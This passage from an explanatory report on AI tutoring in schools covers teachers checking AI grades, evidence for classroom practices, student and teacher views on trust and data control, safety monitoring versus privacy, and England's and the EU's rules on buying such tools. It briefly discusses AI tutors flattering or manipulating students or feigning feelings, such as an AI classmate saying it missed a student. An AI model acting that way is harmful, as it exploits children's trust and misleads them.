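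Checking the AI's grades takes up some of the time that AI grading saves. An English teacher in the study usually needed two to three weeks to return essays, and a programming teacher three or four days. One compromise is to give students the AI's comments at once, labelled as provisional, and hold back the score until the teacher has approved it. In the Medly trial, teachers checked the AI's marks and could change them before the marks counted.

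### Which practices have evidence behind them

*Evaluating the Effects of Assignment Report Usage on Student Outcomes* notes that much of the research on how teachers use tutoring software relies on interviews, surveys or small experiments. For each practice, the table lists the strongest kind of evidence from the studies described here.

| Evidence | Practice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
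| Measured effect on learning | Watching a live dashboard | Two lessons with a rule-based equation tutor (Holstein and Aleven) |
| Measured effect on behaviour | Teaching students to find the AI's errors | A two-hour workshop in France, after which pupils accepted fewer poor suggestions |
| Endorsement only | Setting the AI's task | Teachers' reports (Liu and colleagues) |
| Endorsement only | Reading summaries and logs | Teachers' ratings (Liu and colleagues) |
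| Endorsement only | Keeping the final say on grades | Teachers' reports (Liu and colleagues) |
| Endorsement only | Waiting until students know the basics | Li's advice |

The table may underrate task-setting. In the Turkish trial, students did worse in the exam only if they had used the plain version of GPT-4, which suggests that instructions to the AI can matter. But the researchers tested one carefully prepared prompt, and an ordinary teacher's instructions might work less well.

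Teachers have reason to keep the final say on grades even if doing so doesn't raise test scores, because a student who receives an unfair grade needs someone who can change it.

### Where teachers and students disagree about control

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 students aged 12 to 18 and 15 teachers in Germany. Each person saw eight short picture stories about AI in the classroom, such as one where AI puts students into groups, and discussed how the stories might end well or badly.

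Students and teachers both doubted that an AI could judge what a student needs, and both wanted a teacher to be able to overrule it. They also agreed that some students would choose work that was too easy. The students said they trusted their teachers more than AI, but many teachers expected students to trust AI more, partly because students may suspect a teacher of hidden motives, such as separating troublemakers. Nagashima and colleagues worry that teachers who believe this may give less help than students want.

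Students and teachers also disagreed about who should see student data. Students wanted to decide for themselves, and were mostly willing to share their records with their own teacher but not with parents or classmates. Teachers wanted access to everyone's data. One pointed out that the weakest students would probably opt out, leaving the teacher with records of those who needed the least help. This is a strong objection to making all sharing voluntary, but it does not justify sharing the records with anyone besides the teacher.

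Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima describe the students' views in more detail in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*. Students cared most about controlling their data and were more willing to let a teacher or an AI choose their exercises. They thought the teacher should make the final decision. The 16 students appear to be the same people as in *Mind the Trust Gap*, since their ages and grades match, so the two papers should not count as separate evidence.

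Most participants probably had no experience of such systems in class, so they were reacting to imagined situations. The teachers and students had no known connection, so the study cannot show that any teacher misjudged their own class. Students who say they trust their teacher may still not ask for help. One 12-year-old feared looking stupid if they asked in front of classmates, and a 16-year-old avoided talking to a teacher they disliked.

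### Monitoring for safety and the feeling of being judged

Schools have good reasons to monitor students' conversations with an AI. A student might tell it about self-harm or abuse, or receive dangerous advice from it, and an adult can't respond without knowing about it. Monitoring also shows teachers who is struggling.

But privacy is part of an AI's appeal, as it was for the graduate students who used one despite distrusting it. A school tutor that reports every question doesn't offer that privacy, and *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard* warns that students who feel watched may be less willing to ask candid questions. They might then ask an ordinary chatbot at home, without the school's safeguards.

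One of the German students said that if the teacher could see their data, "I'd be more anxious about seeing the teacher on the next day." Another said that failing a single task would ruin their statistics. Several teachers shared the concern, and one worried that walking over to a student after an alert would look like an accusation. That teacher's solution was to visit every student from time to time, so that a visit would not single anyone out.

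The Lumilo result makes the conflict harder to resolve, because students seemed to work harder when they felt watched. A school could take this as a reason to watch them more, but Holstein told The Hechinger Report that he would not encourage "the feeling of being policed by the teacher". The extra effort was also measured over only two lessons, which is too short a time to show how students would feel after a year.

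Safety alerts reduce students' privacy even when they work well. Suppose students send 10,000 messages in a week, five of which show that a child is in danger. If the software catches four of the five and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, staff will have to read about 54 messages to find those four. That is worth doing, but the other 50 messages may include private things that were no cause for concern.

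It helps to separate safety monitoring from monitoring of learning. The staff member responsible for child protection can receive the safety alerts, while the subject teacher sees only what students find difficult. Teachers could open a full conversation when they have a reason or when it comes up in a random check, and could promise not to grade practice conversations.

Students should know in advance what the software reports to their teacher. One German teacher thought a student might feel less pressure if he didn't know the software would notify his teacher. That might work until he found out, but then he would have reason to distrust both the software and the teacher. Other teachers in the study thought students would accept monitoring if someone explained it, particularly if they already had a good relationship with the teacher.

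### What to check before buying

SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford University brief from August 2026, recommends that schools check how AI tools that students use directly protect students' data, what safeguards keep students from harm, and how deeply students can interact with the tools while nobody is monitoring them. The brief also argues that results depend as much on how teachers or parents use a tutor as on the software.

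The brief suggests comparing a product with what makes human tutoring work: regular sessions, good teaching, responses to the student's progress, and a relationship that keeps the student coming back. A buyer can ask which of these the product reproduces, changes or drops. For example, an AI tutor can offer daily sessions but can't make a student attend them. The brief concludes that AI-led tutoring does not yet qualify as "high-impact tutoring", partly because the term requires a live human tutor, which excludes an AI however well it teaches.

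In England, the Department for Education has published product safety standards for generative AI in schools. Under these standards, suppliers should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, record what students and the AI write, and alert staff to signs of danger. The standards also cover security, privacy, testing and complaints. The January 2026 version added standards on students' thinking and wellbeing, under which AI tutors should offer hints before full solutions and products should not flatter or manipulate students.

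The standards also discourage products from presenting themselves as people with feelings. This is a problem for suppliers of AI classmates, which have names and personalities and may be designed to seem like friends. An AI classmate called Alice could probably still make mistakes in algebra, but a supplier would find it hard to justify having it tell a student that it missed them over the weekend.

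The school still has to check the supplier's claims, assess the risks to students' data, and make sure that the product suits the students' age. It also has to decide who receives alerts, including those sent at night or on weekends, and what happens next, because an alert cannot protect a student until someone reads it.

The European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban therefore covers a tutor that uses a webcam to judge whether a student is bored, or an AI classmate that infers sadness from a student's tone of voice. It does not cover inferring frustration from what a student types. It most likely does not cover Lumilo's "Zzz" either, because that depends on two minutes without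 work, not on how the student looks.

The Act also treats some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what students have learned, even if the result only determines what they study next. This probably covers AI grading and any tutor that assesses students to choose their exercises. An AI classmate that only joins a discussion may not count as high-risk, unless the system behind it also assesses the student.

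An amendment postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Suppliers will then have to manage risks, document the system's accuracy, keep automatic records of its operation, and design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Schools will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell students when such a system helps make decisions about them. Until then, a school can require the supplier's accuracy figures as a condition of the contract.

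Neither the English standards nor the EU Act sets a maximum error rate for an AI tutor or requires proof that students learn from it. A school can look for that proof itself by joining a small trial like those Harrison and colleagues combined to evaluate Medly. In that study, teachers gave the tests, while a separate platform randomly assigned students to groups and analysed the results.

A trial in one class is too small to be conclusive. With 15 students in each group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.7 standard deviations either side of the result, too wide to distinguish a gain as large as Medly's from no gain. A good test beforehand would narrow the interval. Pooling many classes solves this problem but takes longer, and by then the supplier may have changed the model. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend repeating small trials as the product changes. A school can help by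 asking the supplier to announce each change of model and by recording which version its students used.
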